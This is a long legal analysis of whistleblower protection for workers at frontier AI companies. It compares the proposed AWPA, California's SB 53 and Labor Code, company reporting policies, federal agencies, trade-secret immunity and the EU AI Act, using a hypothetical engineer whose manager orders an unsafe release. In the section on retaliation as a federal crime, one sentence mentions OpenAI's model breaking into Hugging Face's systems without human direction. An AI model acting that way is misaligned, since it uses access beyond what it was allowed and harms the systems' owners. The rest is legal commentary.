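The words "reasonably believes" protect a worker who reports to the wrong person by mistake. California's law is stricter. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, a recipient who is not the worker's supervisor must be another covered employee (someone responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents) and must actually have authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A court considers the worker's reasonable belief about what she reported, but the text does not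 extend that standard to her belief about the person she told.

Gitau and colleagues judge that the AWPA supports internal reporting well, which seems right for an ordinary employee. Contractors are in a weaker position because the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the worker. A tester on a staffing agency's payroll who warns a manager at the AI company may therefore have told someone who does not work for her employer. It is also unclear whether an outside director is "working for" the company, although the board may be the obvious place to take a complaint about the chief executive.

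When the engineer's manager orders a release above the safety limit, he already knows the test result. The AWPA does not address whether she has "provided information" by objecting to him. California's Supreme Court settled this question for section 1102.5 in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), where a nightclub's owner fired a bartender who had complained to him about unpaid wages. The court held that a disclosure can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. Congress wrote a similar rule for federal employees in 2012. Because the AWPA has no such rule, an employer could argue that it does not protect an objection made to the person responsible.

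### Does a chat message to the safety team count?

Suppose the engineer sends a chat message about the test to a colleague on the safety team. The AWPA does not require a form or a formal complaint, so the medium should not matter, but protection depends on the colleague's role. If he investigates failed tests or can ask for a release to be held, her message qualifies. If he is a friend who works on something unrelated, she would have to show that she reasonably thought he could act on it. A new employee might think so because of the team's name, but someone who has worked beside him for two years would struggle to persuade a court of this.

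For a report to a colleague to be protected in California, the colleague must actually have the required authority. If the worker is reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, the colleague must also be a covered employee, as a safety researcher usually would be.

The wording of the message matters too. "I'm worried about this launch" conveys almost no information. A message that gives the test result, the limit in the safety framework and the manager's order is much closer to what the statutes describe. She would also have to prove that whoever punished her knew about or suspected the message, which is difficult if only a friend saw it. Posting it in a channel her manager reads would help, because he is an eligible recipient and she could show that he had the chance to see it.

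### SB 53's internal channel

The AWPA protects internal reports but does not require companies to set up a channel for them. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign on company policies, says the whistleblower lawyers Stephen Kohn and Sophie Luskin have urged that step. SB 53 requires a channel only at large frontier developers, but a covered employee at a smaller frontier developer is still protected when telling a manager.

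A covered employee starts the process by anonymously reporting either a breach of SB 53's duties or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must then update her every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. Because the company may not know who she is, it needs a system that can carry messages both ways. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI considers this quarterly sharing the channel's most important feature because it lets the board see both what employees are worried about and how well the channel works.

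However, a quarter is a long time at an AI company. A report made in early January might not reach the directors until the end of March, when the model could already have been on sale for two months.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not require telling that person. However, the exception does not expressly ban telling the accused person or stop them from taking part in the investigation. It also does not apply to a senior manager who is not an officer.

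SB 53 requires the reporting process to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word. LawAI warns that a company might put its own lawyers in charge of the process, or an executive who could be accused in a report. The law also doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. That may be easy, particularly if only covered employees can use the channel or if, for example, the report is about a test that only three people ran.

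Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove if the company works out who made the report. To win a retaliation case, the worker must show that the company connected her with the report, and a company that received it anonymously can deny doing so. She would need other evidence, such as a manager's questions about who had seen the test result, and a way to prove that the report was hers.

### "Good faith" and "reasonable cause"

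A covered employee may use the channel if she believes *in good faith* that her information shows a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has *reasonable cause* for that belief. LawAI points out that an employee who meets only the good-faith standard has used the channel as the law intends, yet has no retaliation claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes her.

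For example, suppose a safety researcher reads in a colleague's two-line summary that a model helped design a pathogen. She files a report that evening, in good faith, without opening the full results. They were one click away, and they show that the model repeated a passage from a textbook. She may well have lacked reasonable cause, because courts usually judge a belief by the facts that the worker knew or could readily have found out.

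Having two standards makes some sense. A company can read a weak report and set it aside with little effort, whereas a lawsuit is expensive. An early, half-formed warning may also be the most useful kind. But an employee who learns that good faith is enough to use the channel will naturally assume that it is enough to keep her job.

California could close the gap by protecting every good-faith report made through the channel and keeping the higher standard for reports to the government. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a flimsy report to give herself a claim, but she would still have to prove that the report contributed to her dismissal, and the company could respond with evidence about her work. The AWPA avoids the gap by applying the same reasonable-belief standard to internal and external reports.

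OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) equates good faith with reasonable belief, so the researcher in the example might also fall outside the company's promise. But she only has to reasonably believe that a safety concern needs further attention, which is far easier to establish than reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties.

### When reporting danger is the worker's job

Reporting problems is part of the job for safety staff. If a law protected only reports that go beyond a worker's duties, it would give the least protection to the people who know most about the risks.

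In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a government conservation officer's reports of farms breaking conservation rules were not protected disclosures, because checking the farms was his job. Congress responded in 2012 by amending the Whistleblower Protection Act so that a disclosure does not lose protection merely because an employee made it in the normal course of duty.

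California's general statute, section 1102.5, expressly protects disclosures that are part of an employee's job. Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, has no such clause, but a court would probably not exclude those disclosures. The section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so excluding reports made as part of that responsibility would leave it with almost nothing to protect.

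The AWPA does not mention job duties either. It protects "any lawful act" of providing information to a listed recipient, with no exception for routine reports. The literal reading that defeated Somers would help a safety tester here. The Labor Department would handle complaints under the bill, and its review board held in *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010) that Sarbanes-Oxley, which has similar wording, protects employees whose duties include reporting. Courts do not have to follow the board, so it would still be worth adding one sentence from the California statute.

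A company could still dismiss a safety tester who had made dozens of protected reports, because the reports would satisfy only one element of her claim. She would also have to link the dismissal to a report. That would be hard if she filed failed results every week and was dismissed a year later for missing deadlines. It would be much easier if her manager had told her to stop putting failures in writing.

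### What the companies' own policies provide

Company policies show where a report would go. The table describes those of five companies as of late 2025 or January 2026, and some may have changed since. It draws on the policies themselves, AIWI's reviews and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

| Company | Published policy | Who receives reports | Anonymous reports | Does the board see them? |
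|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Managers, HR, Legal or Compliance | Yes, with two-way messages | If Compliance escalates them |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its safety framework | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, through an outside platform | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's general code of conduct | Several channels under the code | Yes, with technical safeguards | Unclear |
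| Meta | Only a general code of conduct | Channels under the code, including a hotline | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | No | Managers, HR or Legal | Yes, but with no specified safeguards | Not a listed recipient |

OpenAI investigates credible allegations of misconduct, including intentional violations of its AI safety policies. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. A report of an "AI safety concern" leads only to a review, which the policy distinguishes from a formal investigation. Compliance consults specialists and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

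The engineer would therefore do better to report that her manager had knowingly broken the safety framework than to report only that the model was dangerous. If she reported only the danger, Compliance could conclude that her manager was entitled to make the decision and close the review without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It also lists SB 53 requirements that the policy does not promise to meet: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, a yearly notice of employees' rights, and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and the law binds it either way, but an employee who reads only the policy would not learn of these entitlements. The policy goes further than the law in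 one respect, by opening the anonymous line to all staff and not only to covered employees.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. The officer has the knowledge and authority to act on reports, but is also the executive in charge of the framework and so has to judge complaints that the company is not following it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its models and a general forum for suggesting improvements.

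Outsiders know about the other companies' policies largely from what each company chose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces companies' answers to a survey. Google DeepMind reported that its policy covers safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. It also reported the most complete deadlines of these companies, with a final outcome within 90 days and a right to go to a regulator if the company misses a deadline. xAI reported that its policy covers only violations of law and sets no deadlines. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to accept reports of catastrophic risk as well. LawAI did not count xAI among those developers in January 2026, but xAI probably qualifies now that it belongs to SpaceX. If it does, a policy like the one it described would not meet SB 53's requirement.

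Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public copy. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) rated the quality of the policy as reasonable but criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees deciding whether to speak up are likely to care more about how the company has treated those who did than about the quality of its policy.

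The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) assessed eight companies. Three received full marks for protecting reports about breaches of safety commitments, and the other five received none. All eight scored zero for training staff to use the reporting system and for having an outsider audit it.

### The campaign to publish company policies

In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign, supported by more than 35 signatories, to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of six major companies that had done so. Anthropic published its policy in December. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by late January 2026, and a month earlier AIWI had also listed the French company Mistral as not having done so. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to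 the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

Publication is the less ambitious of AIWI's two goals. AIWI also wants companies to disclose results, such as how many reports they receive, how many reporters later leave and how many complain of retaliation. None of the six companies publishes such figures. Anthropic has come closest, by promising to monitor its system and informally sharing some information about the system's use with the non-profit METR. Other companies do publish statistics on whistleblowing cases, including 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study.

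AIWI also interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies. Many did not know about their employer's reporting system or did not understand it, and some suspected that using it would be pointless or even a trap. At least one former insider said managers automatically learned when an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many interviews it held, and people who talk to a whistleblower organisation may be more distrustful than their colleagues. Still, the lack of knowledge about reporting systems fits the zero scores for training.

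### Should a worker report internally first?

Neither SB 53 nor the AWPA requires a worker to go to the company before the authorities, so the choice is hers. The main argument for going to the company first is speed, since the engineer's company can cancel a launch in an afternoon. If the danger breaks no law, California's attorney general may be unable to act at all, as LawAI finds no clear mandate to intervene in that case.

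People inside the company are also better able to judge the warning. OpenAI's policy describes safety questions as "high context". For example, whether a test result is alarming can depend on how the testers prompted the model and which safeguards they had switched off. A colleague may know within minutes that the result came from faulty software. An internal report also keeps dangerous details, such as a working method for stealing model weights, among people who already have access to them.

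There is some evidence that internal reporting also helps companies. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws, but it at least suggests that a high number of reports is not a sign of a bad company.

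One argument against reporting internally first is that it can expose the worker to retaliation. An employer can retaliate only against someone it can identify or suspects, and an internal report identifies the worker unless it is anonymous. AIWI reports that 75% of the people who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme in 2021 had first raised the matter internally. People who had done so accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the Commission documented. It is plausible that reporting internally first increases the risk of retaliation, but the size of the increase is unknown because the first figure covers successful tipsters and the second covers victims of retaliation. If both figures described the same group, reporting internally first would make retaliation about six times as likely.

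Delay is also a danger, because while an internal review runs, the company can release the model, cut off the worker's access to the evidence or start building a record of her supposed poor performance. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for finishing a review of a safety concern.

Finally, a company that handles an internal report is judging its own conduct. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to be wary of internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's. OpenAI has moved its channel to a compliance team, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the company employs that team too.

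These considerations favor different channels for different reports. A suspected software fault or an overlooked test result is best reported to a colleague who can check it that day. An internal report is less useful when senior managers already know about the danger and have decided to go ahead. The engineer is close to that position. Her best remaining chance inside the company is to reach someone who can overrule her manager, and she would be wise to put the warning in writing and see her own lawyer before sending it.

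## Is a worker protected for going to a regulator or to law enforcement?

In California, the engineer whose manager has ordered the launch may report a breach of the law to any government agency, and her employer may not punish her for it. If the danger breaks no law, she is protected only if she is a covered employee warning the state's Attorney General or a federal authority of a catastrophic risk. The AWPA would protect more kinds of report to more agencies. But protecting the worker does not give the agency power to act, and no American agency has clear, permanent power to stop a dangerous but lawful model. In the European Union, the AI Office has had something close to that power since August 2026.

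### Which agencies does the AWPA cover?

Section 3(a)(1) of the U.S. Senate text lists two groups of outside recipients besides Congress. Subparagraph (A) covers "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General", and subparagraph (B) covers "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". In a federal statute, "the Attorney General" normally means the head of the U.S. Department of Justice, not a state official.

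The bill does not define "appropriate", so a worker who picks the wrong official could lose protection. Subparagraph (B) mostly removes this risk because it does not require the recipient to be "appropriate". A worker who reports badly protected model weights to the Federal Trade Commission, when the FBI would have been the better choice, has still gone to a regulatory agency.

The AWPA is less clear about whether reports to a state agency are protected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has very similar wording, protects reports to a "Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". The AWPA leaves out "Federal", and a court could well treat the omission as deliberate. But Congress has often named the states when it wanted to include them. Its 2008 consumer product safety law lists "the attorney general of a State", and its 2010 consumer finance law lists any "State, local, or Federal" authority.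 Gitau and colleagues propose adding state regulators and attorneys general to the AWPA's list, which would be unnecessary if the text already clearly included them.

The literal reading seems better, since a state attorney general's office is a law enforcement agency in the ordinary sense. But until a court rules on the question, the safer course for a worker under the AWPA would be to send the report to a federal agency as well.

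The engineer may also lose her job before she contacts the government. Suppose she tells her manager on Friday that she will call the Attorney General on Monday, and he dismisses her that afternoon. The AWPA protects an act done "in providing information", and she has not yet provided any to the government. Her best argument would be that she made an internal report when she told her manager what was wrong. California's section 1102.5 directly covers this case by also forbidding retaliation by an employer who believes that an employee "may disclose" a violation, but the section that SB 53 added has no such wording.

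### Helping with an investigation

Section 3(a)(2) of the AWPA protects a worker who starts, testifies in or assists an investigation or legal action by an appropriate agency or the Justice Department. It can therefore protect people who have reported nothing themselves. If federal investigators ask one of the engineer's colleagues to explain the test logs, the company may not demote the colleague for answering.

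"Appropriate" has no broader alternative here, so a worker who cooperates with the wrong agency may have less protection than one who writes to it unprompted. The agency must also be the one investigating or bringing the action, so the AWPA apparently would not protect an engineer who testified for a family suing an AI company over a death. Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, protects testimony in a proceeding about the frauds it covers, no matter who brings the proceeding.

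Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill also does not expressly protect someone who helps a colleague make a disclosure, although the law for federal employees does. The engineer might ask a statistician on another team to check her figures before she sends them to the government. The company could not lawfully dismiss the engineer for her report, but the bill does not expressly protect the statistician, who has given information only to the engineer, and she is not a listed recipient.

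### California's shorter and longer lists

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names only "the Attorney General" and "a federal authority" as outside recipients of a covered employee's report. Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government or law enforcement agency, and to any public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry, but only if they concern violations of law.

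| Recipient | AWPA, if enacted | SB 53, for a catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Section 1102.5, for a violation of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department, including the FBI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US Commerce Department | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California Attorney General | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Local police | Probably | No | Yes |

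Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify whether "the Attorney General" is California's or the country's. The rest of the act strongly suggests California's. It requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature each year, starting on 1 January 2027, on what covered employees have disclosed. The US Attorney General would also already count as a federal authority, so the act would not need to name that office separately.

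The omission of the Office of Emergency Services is stranger. Developers must report critical safety incidents to this office, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where members of the public can also report them confidentially. Yet unless the company has also broken a law, SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who warns the office about a catastrophic risk. She can avoid this gap in protection by writing instead to the Attorney General, who may pass her report to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

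When officials forward a report, more people may learn who wrote it. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. It also requires officials who forward a report to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but that list does not include the employee's identity. SB 53 lets covered employees use the whistleblower hotline that California's Attorney General already runs, and the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, but not afterwards. LawAI's criticism that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore slightly overstated.

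In New York, Section 740 of the Labor Law generally protects a worker's report to a public body only if she has first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and given the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step in several situations, including when she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or that her supervisor already knows and will not act. The engineer's manager knows the test result and has ordered the release anyway, so the engineer could probably go straight to the authorities.

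### What regulators and law enforcement can do with a report

A regulator supervises an industry under powers a legislature has given it. Depending on the statute, it may inspect a company, demand records, impose conditions or take a product off the market before anyone is hurt, often without needing to suspect a crime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, can order a plant to shut down because a safety system is unreliable.

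Police and prosecutors usually need evidence of an offence. Once they have it, they can obtain search warrants, compel testimony and seek prison sentences, but they can't order a company to retest a model just because the last test went badly. California's Attorney General is somewhere between a regulator and law enforcement. The office can sue a company for breaking civil rules such as SB 53, but it does not license AI models or approve their release.

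What a worker puts in her report should depend on who receives it. A regulator with power over the product may need only the test result and an explanation of the danger. A prosecutor needs to know which rule the company broke, who decided to break it and where the evidence is.

### Retaliation as a federal crime

A criminal statute covers workers in every industry who go to federal law enforcement. Section 1513(e) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added through Sarbanes-Oxley, makes it a crime to knowingly harm someone, with intent to retaliate, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Harm includes "interference with the lawful employment or livelihood of any person". The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

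The section covers information about a "possible" offence, so a worker can be wrong about whether the company committed a crime, but the information must be truthful. The statute can still apply if the engineer accurately passes on an email but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Her case is much weaker if the email turns out to be a forgery, even if she honestly believed it was genuine. An ordinary whistleblower statute might protect her in that situation because her belief was reasonable.

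Gitau and colleagues say the section is too narrow to help most whistleblowers and would not cover a report to Congress or an attorney general. They are right about state attorneys general but probably wrong about the US Attorney General. A neighbouring section defines a law enforcement officer as a federal officer or employee with authority to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences, or to supervise such work. That definition fits the US Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, and can also fit investigators at a regulator.

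The greater limitation is that protection requires a federal offence. Lying to federal investigators about the test can be one, as can defrauding investors or wilfully breaking export controls, but releasing a model above the company's own safety limit is not. Even the case of OpenAI's model breaking into Hugging Face's systems is doubtful, because the main federal hacking statute requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and no human directed the model to break in.

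When it applies, section 1513(e) covers people whom the AWPA would leave out. It protects "any person", and the retaliator need not be that person's employer. An outside evaluator who told the FBI about a suspected fraud might be protected if the developer retaliated by ending work she relied on for her livelihood. But she could not start a prosecution herself, and prosecutors would have to prove the developer's motive beyond reasonable doubt. The section is probably most useful to company lawyers, who can cite it when warning an executive against retaliating.

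### Who can act on a danger that breaks no law?

California's Attorney General is the obvious recipient of a worker's report under SB 53, but has limited power over lawful conduct. A large developer that breaches its safety framework or hides an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General may sue for it. When a company has broken no specific rule, the office may have only one option, which is to ask a court to stop a release under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law forbids "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones, but a judge might be reluctant to use such a general rule to settle a dispute about what a new model can do.

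The office also needs people who can understand a technical report. Hirst and Hossain report in *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

The Office of Emergency Services has even less power. It must review incident reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised annual summary. LawAI notes that the office has no clear authority to make a company change anything, so a worker who wants a launch stopped would have to rely on the office to alert someone else.

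At the federal level, the Commerce Department has the most relevant expertise. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and all five major US developers had agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These agreements are voluntary, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that nobody at the companies or in the federal government is legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

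A report to CAISI should still count as a report to a "federal authority" under SB 53. Under the AWPA, an employer could argue that CAISI is not a "regulatory agency", but it belongs to a department that regulates exports. The worker might never find out what happened to her warning. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

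In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed that it could act against a model without waiting for a violation. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. LawAI had written in January that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. The June decision weakens that statement, but it was contested and quickly reversed, so it hardly gives workers a regulator they can count on. According to Transformer, CAISI's tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among the president's advisers. A careful technical warning sent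 to the department's experts might never have reached the people making the decision.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. A rival bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Under either bill, the engineer could go to an agency with the power to stop the model, though the FRONTIER Act would allow this only in an emergency. At the end of November, Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, Lau and colleagues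 report.

For now, a worker in California has good reason to look for a violation, even if the danger worries her more than any breach of the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the engineer's company launches the model and leaves the failed test out of its report, she may have evidence of a violation that the Attorney General can pursue, though by then customers will already have the model.

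### Can a confidentiality agreement stop an external report?

Securities law has the most developed answer. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The Commission does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The Commission knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped from contacting it. It has also applied the rule to private companies. In 2023 it fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees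 give up whistleblower awards.

The whistleblowers who complained to the Commission about OpenAI's agreements in July 2024 relied on this rule. They alleged that the company had made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected to non-disparagement clauses that had no exception for reports to the Commission. They asked the Commission to inspect the company's agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The Commission does not appear to have announced any enforcement action over the complaint, but this is little evidence about the merits, because it does not normally comment on investigations and can close them without explanation.

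Rule 21F-17 would help the engineer only if her report concerned a possible securities violation and went to the Commission. It would not stop her employer from using an agreement to discourage her from reporting a dangerous model to the Commerce Department.

Under Section 3(c) of the AWPA, workers could not waive the bill's protections by contract, so a company could not defend a retaliation claim by pointing to a confidentiality agreement the worker had signed. But the company could leave the agreement in place, and it might still frighten her into silence. Gitau and colleagues propose adding a ban, modelled on Rule 21F-17, that would make the intimidating clause itself illegal. This seems one of their most useful proposals, given how OpenAI's exit agreements worked.

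SB 53 already forbids a frontier developer to enter into a contract that prevents covered employees from making a report protected by the act or by section 1102.5. For other employees in California, section 1102.5 forbids an employer to adopt or enforce a "rule, regulation, or policy" against reporting violations to the government, but it does not mention contracts.

### Trade secrets

A useful warning about an AI model may contain trade secrets, such as how the company trained it or which attack defeats its safeguards. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) gives a person immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims if she discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, *solely* to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity covers contractors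 and consultants as well as employees.

These conditions exclude disclosures to journalists and disclosures partly meant to help a competitor. The section does not excuse other illegal acts, such as breaking into a computer system to get a document. It also covers only claims under trade-secret law, so an employer may still sue for breach of contract unless another rule, such as SB 53's ban, makes the contract unenforceable.

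The immunity also does not necessarily end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He argued that he was reporting illegal conduct. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he had used them. The judge also ordered him to return the documents.

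For AI workers, the most important condition in section 1833(b) is that the disclosure concern a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects a covered employee from retaliation if she warns California's Attorney General of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, but section 1833(b) does not clearly protect her from a trade-secret claim. She could argue that such a lawsuit would itself be retaliation, or that trade-secret law is not meant to punish a confidential warning to a public official. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is certain to succeed.

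The AWPA could make this problem worse because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. Suppose a worker reports that her company failed to respond to a substantial danger, and her report includes a secret training method. The company could argue that the immunity does not apply because the failure she reported broke no law, so revealing the method was unlawful and the AWPA does not protect her report. A court might well reject this argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every disclosure that the AWPA protects. Meanwhile, a worker can reduce the risk by describing what the model did and where the evidence is, and leaving out technical details the agency does not need.

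### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 lets workers report internally or go straight to an authority, though it encourages them to try the internal channel first when it is likely to work and they do not fear retaliation. Employers with at least 50 workers must generally set up an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Each member state must name authorities to receive external reports. These authorities have the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. The conditions for protection are stricter for workers who go public.

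The directive covers more people than the American laws, including contractors, trainees, job applicants, suppliers' staff and colleagues who help with a report, for example by checking its figures. To be protected, a worker must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in a field the directive covers. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating its text. Authorities must keep her identity confidential, with narrow exceptions. If she reports anonymously and is later identified, she is still protected.

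The directive also has a simpler rule for trade secrets. A worker can lawfully disclose one under EU trade-secret law if she reasonably believes that doing so is necessary to expose the breach and her report meets the directive's other conditions. She does not have to show that reporting was her sole purpose.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to infringements of that act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. The proposal would not change Article 87, but workers can only report infringements of duties that already apply, so postponing the high-risk duties would also delay some of the reports that Article 87 would protect.

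The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can break the law even if the company fully follows its own weak safety framework. This largely closes the gap that American whistleblowers face.

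The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches in any official EU language, stay anonymous and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox. AIWI, whose founder Karl Koch advised the office while it was preparing the tool, calls it the first whistleblowing channel in the world dedicated to AI. For the first eight months, users had confidentiality but not the legal protection of Article 87. To be protected by the directive, someone who lost her job after using the tool in that period had to show that her report also concerned a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

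Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office is therefore a better place to send evidence of an unaddressed danger than any single American agency.

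The engineer in California could also use the tool, but at considerable risk. The directive works through the national laws of the member states, which would be hard to enforce against an employer in San Francisco. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of American law, not of the EU's AI Act, and the AI Office is not a "federal authority" under SB 53. Even if the same facts also violated SB 53, she would have to persuade a court that a foreign regulator counts as a "government or law enforcement agency". She would be safer sending her report to California's Attorney General first.

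## What protection is there for telling Congress, the press or the public?

The AWPA would protect a worker who reports an AI violation or security vulnerability to any member or committee of Congress, even if she has told nobody else. It would not protect her for giving the same information to a journalist or posting it online, and SB 53 does not protect those disclosures either. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects some public disclosures, mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is urgent.

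### Why do statutes name Congress separately?

A statute that protects reports to an "agency" probably does not protect reports to Congress. In *Hubbard v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal court is not a "department or agency", and overruled an earlier decision that had treated Congress as a department. The Dodd-Frank Act definition under which Paul Somers lost his case would also exclude someone who had told only Congress.

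Congressional committees can investigate matters that regulators and prosecutors cannot, because they may look into anything on which Congress could legislate and do not need to suspect a violation. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the Constitution shields its members from lawsuits over what they reveal in a hearing. But Congress cannot order a company to withdraw a model unless it passes a law.

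A single member of Congress has much less power than a committee. Committees can issue subpoenas, often on the chair's decision, while other members can only ask for information. A chair's letter may not achieve much either. In July 2026, Grassley (2026) complained that Meta had still not fully answered questions he had sent it 15 months earlier. Most chairs will change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey predicting that Democrats will then issue a large number of subpoenas. A worker whose warning led to no action this year may therefore have reason to send it again.

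### Who counts as Congress?

Section 3(a)(1)(C) of the AWPA covers reports to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", the same words as in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The member does not have to sit on a relevant committee or belong to the majority. The AWPA also protects people who assist "any investigation of Congress". Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who assist an investigation by a member or committee, but only if the investigation concerns the frauds and securities violations that the act covers.

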